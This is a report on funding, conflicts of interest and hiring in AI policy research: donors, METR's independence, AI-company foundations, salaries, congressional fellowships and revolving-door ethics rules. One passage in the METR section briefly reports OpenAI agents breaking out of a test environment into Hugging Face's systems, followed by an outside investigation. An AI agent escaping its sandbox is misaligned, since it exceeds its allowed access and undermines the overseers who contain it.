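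A general collapse in AI shares would do more damage, because Meta is an AI developer too. The Next Web argues that funding for outside scrutiny of AI will increasingly rise and fall with the value of the companies under scrutiny. A crash in their shares would shrink that funding just when investors' panic might tempt the companies to cut corners. The warning is sensible for the money about to arrive, but it exaggerates the problem so far, since the Facebook fortune paid for most of the scrutiny that exists today.

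Coefficient's grantees also depend heavily on a single funder, whatever happens to share prices. Its staff acknowledged this in an October 2025 post, writing that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety and asking other donors to correct its blind spots. New donors who give their money to Coefficient to distribute would not solve this problem.

### Donors on the other side

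Groups that oppose AI regulation have donors with a more direct financial interest. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited money for elections. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. Many of them own stakes in AI companies and would gain from lighter rules. There is no sign that they have given away their right to profit from those stakes, as Moskovitz and Tuna did with Anthropic.

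The safety side does worse on disclosing its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that Leading the Future names all its donors. Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, an advocacy group that almost certainly has donors it does not name. The safety side's main political operation works largely through Public First Action, a non-profit that can keep its donors secret. One of its donors, Anthropic, has announced that it gave $20 million.

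Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told the New York Post that a "huge ecosystem" was spreading "AI doomerism", but his own group also belongs to an ecosystem. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes how IBM and its allies spent months talking to lawmakers who were considering rules for frontier models. Afterwards Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-chaired the House's AI task force, said that more of his colleagues were questioning whether the models were dangerous. Obernolte may have reached his own view, as RAND's researchers may have reached theirs, and shared funding is no more proof of control in one case than in the other.

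### METR as a third party

METR is a non-profit that tests how capable and how risky frontier models are. Its results are useful only if people outside the AI companies trust them. Foundation for Freedom Online calls METR Anthropic's "favored" evaluator. It objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither point has much to do with whether METR's tests are accurate, and RAND's federal income makes it less dependent on Coefficient.

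Funding is the more serious concern. METR told Transformer that it does not accept money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It said it was stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Its links to Coefficient are harder to measure. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* lists more than $10 million for METR, but most of that seems to have gone to a joint project with RAND, and the page warns that many of its figures are unconfirmed.

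The rule as METR described it does not clearly cover donations from an ordinary Anthropic engineer who has become a millionaire and never deals with METR at work. It also does not address cases where an executive gives to a pooled fund, such as one of Coefficient's, which then makes a grant to METR. Tarbell avoids the first problem because it currently takes no personal donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

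In February 2026, Anthropic revised its frontier safety framework to recommend that independent bodies review companies' safety claims, and it required those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that Anthropic's employees were socially close to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

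OpenAI's behaviour is some evidence against the idea that METR works for Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, along with Redwood Research, which had received $36.6 million from Coefficient the previous November. OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic and would have been foolish to let in people it believed were working for its rival.

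The same investigation shows that evaluators also depend on AI companies for access. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices, which was possible only because OpenAI had agreed to it. An evaluator that upsets a company may not be invited back, even if it has never taken money from anyone in the industry. Financial auditors have a similar problem, but the law requires public companies to have an audit.

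METR is financially independent of the companies it tests because they don't pay it, and this matters a good deal. But it is not yet independent of the social circle that produced Anthropic, and it has no right of access to a company that refuses it. Publishing every large donation, including the original source of money from pooled funds, would address part of the objection. Researchers could also check whether METR has been more lenient with Anthropic's models than with others of similar ability.

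### Foundations built on AI shares

The donors who matter most in a few years may be much closer to the companies than Moskovitz is. Together the new sources are far larger than Good Ventures:

| Source | Approximate value | Connection to an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $7.9 billion (June 2024) | Founders made their money at Facebook and invested early in Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion (January 2026) | Owns 26% of OpenAI and shares almost all its directors |
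| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion at the November 2026 offering | Will receive 5% of Anthropic's shares |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledges | $112 billion at the November 2026 offering | Donors run the company |

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit parent, appoints the company's entire board, with oversight from California's attorney general, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that in January 2026 all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the foundation and the company were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles".

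OpenAI says the overlap serves the mission. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote that the more the company succeeds, the more its non-profit parent will have to give away. That is true, but because the foundation gets richer when OpenAI does and its directors have a duty to OpenAI, it is a poor source of money for a policy institute studying whether OpenAI should face stricter rules. For that purpose, its grants are more like corporate money than like Coefficient's grants.

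Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation also controls a large drug company, but critics of OpenAI interviewed by the Chronicle say the foundation's board is fully independent. California set another precedent in the 1990s, when it made non-profit health insurers that became businesses put their charitable assets into separate foundations with separate boards.

The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year. On $130 billion, that would be $6.5 billion. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web. However, most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, which might be difficult to sell quickly.

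The foundation's early grants do not suggest that it buys silence. PICO California, a network of community groups, received $450,000 for general support, with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities. PICO belonged to a coalition that campaigns for the foundation to be more accountable, and planned to remain in it. However, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised its restructuring, including members of the coalition, to look for links to Elon Musk, who was suing it. The non-profits saw this as intimidation, and a small think tank that could not afford lawyers might well decide to avoid the subject.

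Anthropic announced its own fund in October 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public. It pledged 5% of its shares, and *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the total earmarked for good causes by the company, its founders and its employees at roughly 20%. Each founder held about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83, 80% of the seven founders' shares was worth about $112 billion, the figure that *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives for their pledge.

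Donors may not fulfill their pledges, their shares may lose value, and much of the money will go to other causes, such as malaria and animal welfare. But policy research is cheap. New giving from OpenAI's and Anthropic's wealth could reach $37 billion a year, according to one widely quoted projection. If 1% of that went to AI policy, it would be $370 million, more than 18 times what FAI raised in 2025.

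Berger says that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He points out that it has no stake in the rivalry between the two companies, and that the OpenAI Foundation hired one of his colleagues to lead its work on disease. Coefficient could make the claim more convincing by publishing how much of its AI money comes from Anthropic's staff, and by letting donors with no AI shares fund its grants to evaluators.

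Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so institutes have a little time to write their own rules on donations. Such rules are much easier to adopt before anyone has offered money. In March 2026 Transformer found that Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, accepted money from large AI companies. Three other research groups, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had published no policy on donations from the companies' employees.

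## Who gets hired, and for what

An institute that refuses all money from AI companies can still employ researchers who used to work for one or hope to do so next. Job notices are useful evidence about hiring because an employer has to describe the work, and often the pay, before it knows who will apply.

### The work itself

In late 2025 the Frontier Model Forum advertised for a Director of Programs to supervise its research and the staff who do it. It wanted someone good at "identifying consensus across diverse viewpoints and perspectives". The director runs the workshops and reviews behind the Forum's papers and keeps in regular touch with the member firms' research teams. The Forum asked for a record of managing joint writing projects but did not ask candidates to have published their own research.

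The Frontier Model Forum's more specialised posts are similar. Its *AI Biosecurity Manager* notice requires the manager to "drive forward consensus viewpoints" on biological risks, but also to document "both convergence and gaps across the industry". A public list of the gaps would be more useful to a regulator than another statement of what the firms agree on. But the manager writes some documents for publication and others only for circulation, so the disagreements may never be made public.

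Brookings' July 2024 advertisement for a head of its AI initiative, *Senior Fellow and Director, Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technology Initiative* (2024), required at least ten years' experience and a proven ability to do in-depth policy research. The director spends 20% of the time on that research and 80% on running the initiative, including raising money for it. Candidates had to show that they could raise money, and the director has to make the initiative's vision "compelling to funders and policymakers".

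At Brookings, the person who sets the AI agenda with colleagues is also the main contact for major institutional donors. This is the clearest evidence so far of how donors can influence Brookings' choice of topics. The Forum's notice lists no fundraising.

Anthropic divides its policy work between two teams. The Anthropic Institute, a research unit launched in 2026, studies the effects of AI on jobs, security and society. Anthropic advertised for an analyst to find out what the company's teams were learning and explain it to managers and the public. The policy team, which promotes the company's positions, wanted an adviser to settle what those positions are. According to Anthropic's *Public Policy, Strategic Advisory* notice, the job includes "moderating dissent, calling the question" and recording the result. The Forum does similar work, but it needs wording that six competitors will accept,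 while the adviser can end an argument inside one company.

| Post | Education | Experience | Who approves the output | Name on the output | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, Director of Programs | Advanced degree an advantage | "Significant" programme management; no number of years | Inside and outside experts review it; final approval not stated | The Forum's | Not stated |
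| Brookings, director of the AI initiative | Bachelor's required, PhD strongly preferred | At least 10 years | The author, after quality review | The author's | $232,000-$305,000 |
| Anthropic, Institute analyst | Bachelor's or equivalent | At least 7 years | Not stated | Not stated | $295,000-$345,000 |
| Anthropic, public policy adviser | Bachelor's | 8 years or more preferred | Policy, legal, communications and research staff, by consensus | The company's | $265,000-$295,000 |

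Anthropic's job notice for the Institute analyst does not identify who could stop a candid paper that might hurt sales. This omission matters because Anthropic promised, when it launched the Institute, to report "candidly" on what it was learning, using information that only developers have. Brookings has settled who has that power over its own scholars, at least for their conclusions.

Whether a paper names its authors also affects their careers. Brookings credited seven people on one piece in December 2026, while the Frontier Model Forum lists its papers without individual authors. A Brookings researcher builds a public record that any later employer can read, including the parts a lab might dislike. A Forum employee has less to show outsiders, but the member firms' experts have attended the workshops and know who did the work.

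### From Brookings to the Forum

Chris Meserole has worked for both a think tank and an industry forum. On 25 October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced that they had chosen him as the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. He had most recently run the AI initiative at Brookings, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

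Chris Meserole's background suited the job. The Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole* describes his training in computational social science and in interpretable machine learning, which aims to make a model's decisions understandable. While at Brookings, he also organised unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese on AI and national security, and co-led an international group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism. Leading such meetings teaches someone how to get people who do not trust one another to agree on a text, which is much of what the Forum does.

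The move changed which subjects he worked on, but it doesn't show that he changed his mind about anything. At Brookings he had published and testified on the use of AI for surveillance and repression. The Forum's workstreams cover biological, nuclear and cyber risks, the security of the models, and the companies' safety frameworks. He is an expert on several AI problems, but he now works on the ones that six developers have agreed to discuss and has less time for the others.

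Pay may have been one attraction. The Forum paid Meserole $288,172 for his first stint as director, a little over eight months to June 2024. Unless that figure includes one-off payments, his annual rate was above $305,000, the top of Brookings' range for his old post.

Brookings replaced him with Elham Tabassi, who started in March 2025. She came from NIST, the federal standards agency, after more than 25 years in the civil service (Brookings, 2025). She was the lead author of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used guide, and had invented an algorithm for judging the quality of fingerprint images that became a global standard. Brookings had strongly preferred a PhD but hired her with a bachelor's and a master's in electrical engineering.

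### Other staff

Outsiders can learn much less about the Forum's other employees because they cannot look up who wrote its papers. Its job notices do show whom it would like to hire. For the biosecurity post, it favoured people who had tested whether AI models could help with biological weapons, or who had worked with government programmes or national laboratories. The Forum is also a very small employer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Careers* page listed no vacancies in March 2026.

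Brookings' technology scholars are easier to identify. Brookings' *Center for Technology Innovation* page features four of them:

- Nicol Turner Lee directs the centre and is a senior fellow.
- Darrell West is a senior fellow and holds a named chair in governmental studies.
- Cameron Kerry is a visiting fellow.
- Mark MacCarthy is a nonresident senior fellow.

Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, also writes for the centre. Other parts of Brookings have AI scholars too, including Tabassi in the global economy programme. The public evidence covers one person at the Forum and a handful at Brookings, far too few to tell whether either prefers people from industry. It does show that Brookings draws on engineers and former officials as well as career academics.

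### Fellows with a second employer

Think tanks give affiliations to many people who work mainly elsewhere. A nonresident or visiting fellow may publish through the institute and use its name while working for a university, law firm or company. The institute gets expertise it could not afford full time. Readers who see "Brookings fellow" under an article may assume that Brookings is the author's only employer.

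Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has also held roles at two policy institutes and an AI company. Lawfare's *Anton Korinek* lists him as a nonresident fellow at Brookings and as head of the economics work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in Britain. In June 2025 his business school, UVA Darden (2025), described him as a visiting fellow at Brookings and announced that he was joining a council of economists that Anthropic had set up to study AI's economic impact. In early 2026 he took leave from the university to join Anthropic's own economics team.

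In mid-March 2026, Brookings' *Anton Korinek* page disclosed the council seat in its first paragraph. It is less clear how long Korinek kept the Brookings affiliation after joining the company. In August 2026, UVA Darden's *Anton Korinek* page still listed him as a visiting fellow at Brookings, but university pages are often out of date.

An arrangement like this one can benefit the public, because Korinek studies how AI could change work and wages and Anthropic can see how its customers use AI. Nothing suggests that the council seat influenced what he wrote. But Brookings' rule that outside work be posted online does not cover nonresident fellows. Brookings posted Korinek's council seat anyway, so it would give up little by extending the rule to everyone who publishes under its name.

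### Ways in

The most junior position at Brookings is an internship. Brookings' *Fall 2026, Research Internship, Center for Technology Innovation* (2026) listed pay of $18.40 an hour for at least 20 hours a week over about 12 weeks, which comes to about $4,400 at the minimum hours. The internship is open to master's students, recent graduates and students who have finished two years of university, but not to doctoral students. Interns also may not work from ten states, including California, where most of the leading labs are.

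Research analysts come next. They handle data and help scholars draft papers. In February 2026, a Brookings team that studies workers and technological change offered $60,000 to $66,000 for a one-year post. Brookings' *Research Analyst* (2026) required a bachelor's degree and two years' experience, and listed AI adoption among the relevant subjects. That April, an education centre offered $63,500 to $67,000 for a post funded until the end of 2029 (Brookings' *Research Analyst* (2026)).

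Training fellowships offer a faster way in, but very few people get one. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports that the institute chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants, or about one in 190. IAPS also hired ten new staff that year. The review does not give the fellows' stipend or list where earlier fellows went to work. Such a list would show whether the programme mainly supplies government, other institutes or the labs.

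AI companies also help train newcomers. Anthropic's fellows programme funds four months of safety research and provides mentors, though the work is technical and has little to do with policy. Future Impact runs a research programme for people entering the field, and its *Meet our project leads!* lists Séb Krier, a member of Google DeepMind's policy team, among the AI policy project leads. He was previously head of regulation at the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. His experience makes him a very well-informed teacher, but beginners will also learn from him which questions seem important to people inside a lab.

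### What the labs pay

An AI company can influence outside advice just by offering better jobs to the people who write it. Two job notices are unusually comparable because both employers wanted a China specialist. Brookings' *Fellow/Senior Fellow, China Center* (2025) advertised posts in Washington. In *Geopolitics Analyst, Policy*, Anthropic sought someone with strong Mandarin-language research skills to follow AI development abroad, with Washington as one possible location. Anthropic counted think-tank experience in a candidate's favour.

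| Post | Advertised salary |
|---|---|
| Brookings, China Center fellow | $130,000-$170,625 |
| Brookings, China Center senior fellow | $186,000-$225,000 |
| Anthropic, geopolitics analyst | $265,000-$295,000 |

At the midpoint of each range, Anthropic would pay 86% more than Brookings pays a fellow and 36% more than it pays a senior fellow. OpenAI listed salaries of $171,000 to $280,000 in *Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs* (2026) and $252,000 to $280,000 in *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs*. Both jobs also came with shares in the company, which could be worth more than the salary.

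An Institute analyst with seven years' experience could earn at least $295,000 at Anthropic, while the salary range for the director of Brookings' whole AI initiative started at $232,000. The Brookings job notice was two years older and San Francisco is expensive, but neither fully explains the difference.

Salaries give people a reason to leave, but nobody has published a count of how many do. Those who have left include Korinek, who joined Anthropic, and Joshua Meltzer, who went from Brookings to Amazon Web Services. The Anthropic Institute's two other founding hires were Matt Botvinick, a fellow at Yale Law School who had previously worked at Google DeepMind, and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social effects at OpenAI. Labs also recruit from one another.

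It is unclear whether such departures make an institute's advice more or less critical of the labs. If the researchers who leave are the ones who get on well with the labs, those who stay will be more critical on average, and the institute's papers may become tougher. The loss of experience is more certain. A senior researcher who joins a lab takes ten years of knowledge about how the companies behave, and the institute may have to hire a 25-year-old on a one-year contract as a replacement. The senior researcher may keep publishing, but as a lab employee.

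### Writing for a future employer

Researchers who might want one of these jobs have some reason to be careful about what they publish. In hiring for its Institute post, Anthropic asked for a record of work aimed at outside audiences, so it presumably reads what candidates have written. A researcher earning $60,000 a year on a contract that ends next spring may well wonder how a paper will look to a company that pays four times as much. Brookings' conflict policy does not mention job negotiations, let alone jobs that a scholar only hopes to get.

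There is no direct evidence that this changes what people publish, and there is some reason to think the effect is limited. Because labs compete for staff, a paper that embarrasses OpenAI may not hurt its author's chances at Anthropic and might improve them. Companies also need employees who can spot weaknesses in a policy, and published criticism is evidence of that skill. Researchers are more likely to be cautious on questions where all the labs have the same interest, such as whether the law should let victims sue them or limit how much computing power they can use, because taking a hard line there could offend every potential employer.

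Because Brookings names its authors, it would be fairly easy to test whether scholars write more favorably about a lab in the two years before they join it. Nobody could run the same test on the Forum. Someone could collect the papers of every Brookings scholar who later joined a lab, then compare them with papers by colleagues who stayed to see whether opinion in general had shifted.

### Hiring people who agree

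Recruiters can also narrow the range of advice by picking people who already see the problem as they do. In its *Head of AI Security* notice, the Frontier Model Forum wanted someone with "a clear passion for advancing frontier AI safety and security". In its *Operations Manager* notice, it sought much the same passion in the person who would manage its budget and payroll. Anthropic hoped that its geopolitics analyst would find the company's mission compelling, and it tells candidates on the application form that it values their reasons for applying "highly".

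Most employers want staff who believe in the work. AI Now, for example, is unlikely to hire someone who thinks technology companies have too little power. Such selection is a greater concern when many employers recruit through the same channels. 80,000 Hours, a careers site with roots in effective altruism, lists the Forum among its employers and links the entry to its advice on preventing an AI-related catastrophe. *Intern, Governance Studies, Center for Technology Innovation (Summer 2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism website, advertised a Brookings technology internship as a way to build a career in AI safety. Brookings' own notices for such internships also mention privacy, mass communications and digital inclusion, and the internships are open to students of any subject.

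Advertising a job on a particular website affects who applies, and a student who worries mainly about AI and policing may never see the advertisement. Very selective programmes add to the problem. Even if only one in 20 of IAPS's applicants was good enough, it would have had about 280 strong candidates for 29 places. Its selectors could have filled the whole cohort with excellent people who shared their priorities.

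This wouldn't matter much if institutes had different priorities, as FAI and AI Now do, but it would matter more if the programmes that train most newcomers all focused on the same risks. To find out, the programmes could ask applicants to rank a list of AI problems and publish the average rankings of those they accepted and those they rejected, at almost no cost.

### The shortage of people who know

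Employers can fairly reply that they have little choice. Few people have tested a frontier model for dangerous biological abilities, and many of them did so at a lab or with a lab's help. An institute that refused to hire any of them would be independent but might give bad advice. Anthropic (2026) argues that good research on AI's social effects, like good safety research, needs close contact with frontier systems. This is partly true, though the company benefits if people believe it.

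Tabassi's career suggests that expertise can also come from outside the labs. She learned to evaluate AI systems at a public agency and brought that knowledge to Brookings. Researchers can also study many useful questions without inside access, such as how a liability law would work or how smugglers get AI chips into China, a topic IAPS has studied.

Plenty of people also want to learn, and more than 5,600 applied to a single fellowship. But the field lacks paid training places and senior jobs that can compete with a lab's offer. With $1 million a year from a foundation, an institute could raise ten fellows' salaries by $100,000 each, which would cover most of the pay gap between Brookings and Anthropic for China specialists. The grant would be less exciting than one for a new research centre, and the institute would depend on the foundation to keep paying.

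Government has a similar shortage. In 2025 IAPS mapped the gaps in AI security expertise across federal agencies and proposed a way to bring in specialists quickly during a national security crisis. Many of them would probably have to come from the labs.

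## Careers between think tanks, AI companies and government

Federal offices that need AI specialists can hire them, borrow them from another employer or let a non-profit pay for them. A researcher might begin with a fellowship in a Senate office, go to an agency on loan from a think tank, take a political appointment and then leave for an AI lab. Few people take all of these steps, but each one comes with a different source of pay and different ethics rules.

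### Who pays, and under which rules

The host office pays almost nothing for a placement fellow but decides what the fellow works on. Under Senate rules, anyone who works full time in an office for more than 90 days a year and is paid by an outsider must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Under House ethics guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that would benefit their sponsoring organisation. These rules cover fellows and their sponsors but hardly apply to the sponsors' donors.

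An executive agency can also borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Act does not cover companies, so OpenAI could not lend an engineer this way. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The person usually stays on the home employer's payroll, and the agency repays all, some or none of the cost.

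People on loan to the government are subject to 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal law that bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. A RAND researcher on loan to the Commerce Department would have to stay out of decisions about RAND's contracts but could help write a chip rule that RAND had recommended.

The government pays political appointees, and Section 208 applies to them too. Many have to sell shares in companies that their work affects, although they can postpone the capital gains tax. A separate rule generally bars officials from working on cases involving an employer they left within the past year, unless an ethics officer permits it. Temporary advisers can keep their outside jobs if the government expects them to work no more than 130 days in a year. David Sacks stayed at his venture capital firm while advising the White House on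 AI under this arrangement, and the White House gave him waivers for some of his investments.

Once an official leaves, the new employer pays, and 18 U.S.C. 207 limits contact with former colleagues:

| Who | What they may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who worked for the executive branch | Represent others to the government on a specific case, contract or grant they personally worked on | Permanently |
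| Anyone who worked for the executive branch | The same, for specific matters under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| Senior officials (those paid above about $195,000 in 2025) | Ask their former department for official action on someone else's behalf | One year |
| Cabinet secretaries and others at the top | The same, extended to top officials across the executive branch | Two years |
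| Senators | Lobby either house of Congress | Two years |
| House members | Lobby either house of Congress | One year |
| Senior congressional staff | Lobby their old office or committee, or the whole Senate if they worked there | One year |

None of the restrictions in the table stops an official from taking a job at a lab. They mostly limit contact with the government, so a former official can usually advise a company on whom to approach and what to say, as long as someone else makes the contact. The permanent ban does not cover general rules, because they don't involve specific parties, so a mid-level official who drafted an export regulation could lobby the same agency about it on a company's behalf the week after leaving.

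The limit applies to congressional staff only if they earn at least 75% of a member's salary. Members earn $174,000, so the threshold is $130,500, which excludes most of the legislative assistants who handle AI. The limit probably doesn't apply to fellows paid by non-profits either.

The one-year and two-year bans on former officials contacting their old department do not apply to people doing their jobs for an accredited university. A senior official who moves to CSET, which is part of Georgetown, can therefore ask the old department for a decision on the university's behalf immediately, while one who moves to Brookings has to wait a year.

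Former members of Congress can work for industry groups while they are still barred from lobbying Congress. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) noted in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, that Kyrsten Sinema, elected to the Senate as a Democrat, and Garret Graves, a former Republican congressman, co-chair the AI Infrastructure Coalition. Its members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and ExxonMobil. Sinema and Graves both left office in January 2025. Sinema may not lobby Congress until January 2027, but she may still help run the coalition and contact the executive branch.

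Some influence involves no contact with a federal agency. Rich Glick, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, has a consulting firm that represents data centre companies in negotiations at PJM, which operates the electricity market for 13 states and Washington, DC. His old agency regulates PJM, but PJM is not part of the government. Tanglis and O'Grady pointed out that work of this kind does not appear in lobbying disclosures either.

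### Three placement fellowships

Horizon, TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) all put technical people into government, but only Horizon concentrates on AI and biotechnology.

| Programme | Began | People placed | Latest class | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 2022 | More than 80 by early 2026 | 35 in 2026 | Congress, agencies, think tanks |
| TechCongress | 2015 | 130 by December 2025 | 15 in 2026 | Congress |
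| AAAS | 1973 | More than 4,600 alumni | 148 in 2025-26 | Mostly agencies and Congress |

The Horizon figures come from the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's latest call for applicants. Fellows train part time for about ten weeks, then approach and interview with possible hosts. Most get more than one offer. Past hosts include the Commerce and State departments, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on competition with China, FAI and Carnegie. Placements last six months for junior fellows and a year for others, and many can renew.

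Horizon offers $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, plus $17,000 in place of benefits. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, argued in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that very high pay would attract people who would not work for a government salary afterwards. Pay for a standard fellow has since risen by 24%, which means a larger pay cut for those who move to a government job.

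Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, is Horizon's largest recorded funder. It gave 39% of the $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024 listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings. Another 46% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both run donor-advised funds, which let people give without being named in the filings, so outsiders cannot tell whether that money came from new donors or the same ones. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026).

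Horizon also helps fund the other two programmes. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. The grants are modest, but they are relevant to whether the three programmes count as separate sources of advice.

TechCongress relies on general-purpose foundations. The Packard Foundation has given it $900,000 in two grants, according to Packard's *TechCongress Foundation*, and Hewlett gave $500,000 in 2023 and $250,000 in 2024, all for general support. InfluenceWatch's critical profile, *TechCongress Foundation*, traces the seed money to a Ford Foundation initiative and to LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who sits on Microsoft's board.

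The 2026 fellows work for both parties. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists eight with Democratic members or committee staff, six with Republicans and one with the House Appropriations Committee. TechCongress had hoped for 20 fellows. Kent Keil advises Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, on AI and quantum technology, while Katherine Jin works on AI regulation and data centres for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat. Earlier fellows supported a bipartisan Senate bill that would have made companies assess the effects of their AI systems (TechCongress, 2025). They also built the House a tool for submitting bills electronically.

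AAAS is far larger, but AI is a small part of its work. Only six of the 38 fellows it sent to Congress in 2025-26 belonged to its special AI group, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). The whole class was also much smaller than the previous year's, which had 281 fellows according to AAAS's *Program History*, though late security clearances can still change the total. AAAS sends most of its fellows to federal agencies, which usually pay for them, so cuts in agency budgets are a likely reason for the fall. Scientific societies and foundations pay for most of the congressional places. Agency funding avoids the problem of private donors, but a programme that depends on it can shrink quickly when an administration wants fewer scientists.

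### What fellows do next

Horizon reports that more than 90% of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government, which could include think tanks. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) uses a narrower measure, reporting that 35 of the program's 130 fellows, or 27%, had become full-time congressional staff by December 2025. The latest five include Connor Sandagata, who handles AI and export controls for Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, and Dhruv Kathuria, who covers emerging technology and consumer protection for Representative Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat.

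Neither figure shows what these people would have done without the fellowship, since someone who applies to work in Congress probably already wants a government career. *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, a study by Harvard's People Lab, compared how careers changed for fellows and for finalists with much the same background and motivation. It followed more than 2,000 applicants to four American programmes, none of them devoted to AI. In the first year after the programme, fellows' chances of working in government were 30 percentage points higher than those of finalists. The gap later narrowed but remained eight years after the fellowship began.

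The effect on AI fellows could be smaller. One of the four programmes, the Presidential Management Fellows, was a route into a permanent federal job, and none of them recruited mainly people whom a lab might pay $300,000. But the finding suggests that a one-year grant can shape who works in government long after it ends, which is why supporters value these programmes and critics worry about them.

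### The argument over Horizon's fellows

Politico's October 2023 report on Open Philanthropy's fellows caused trouble mainly because of where the fellows worked. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help him write AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a fellow whose salary Open Philanthropy funded. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat working on licences for AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

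Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would bind companies sooner. Lazzaro's claim that the network was influencing Washington "covertly" is overstated, because Open Philanthropy had published the names, hosts and previous jobs of the first 15 fellows. However, a voter reading one of Blumenthal's statements on AI would have had no reason to look for that list.

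Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, leaves the agenda to the fellow and the host, and turns down donors who want to influence particular policies. Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and supplied almost $3 million for the first class, but he described the relationship as "really hands-off". On fellows who came from AI companies, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some former employees were "quite critical based on what they've seen there".

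By 2025 the complaint had shifted to export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* objected that fellows were helping to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, a cause many effective altruists support. Horizon's profile of one fellow mentioned her work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow before he introduced a bill that would give American customers priority over foreign buyers of top chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had worked on it.

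The bill is weak evidence against Horizon. Many Republicans favour being tough on China, so Banks could have wanted the bill anyway and picked a fellow who knew about chips for that reason. The Examiner also reported that Horizon had sent more fellows to Republican offices than to Democratic ones, nine compared with six, and that some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, told the paper that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That describes Blumenthal's fellow fairly well, but it is a less accurate description of a data scientist who is paid by a foundation and spends the year working on rules that chip makers dislike.

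Both articles traced the arrangement to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which makes sense for fellows in agencies. But the Act's definition of a federal agency names bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not the offices of senators and representatives. Fellows in congressional offices probably depend on the looser House and Senate rules, so reforming the Act might not affect the most disputed placements.

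A fellow's influence depends partly on how much other help the office has. In October 2026 no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, according to Irwin's *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office...* (2026). Committees have more technical staff, but the party in power hires most of them. In a typical member's office, a fellow with a computer science degree may well know more about AI than anyone else.

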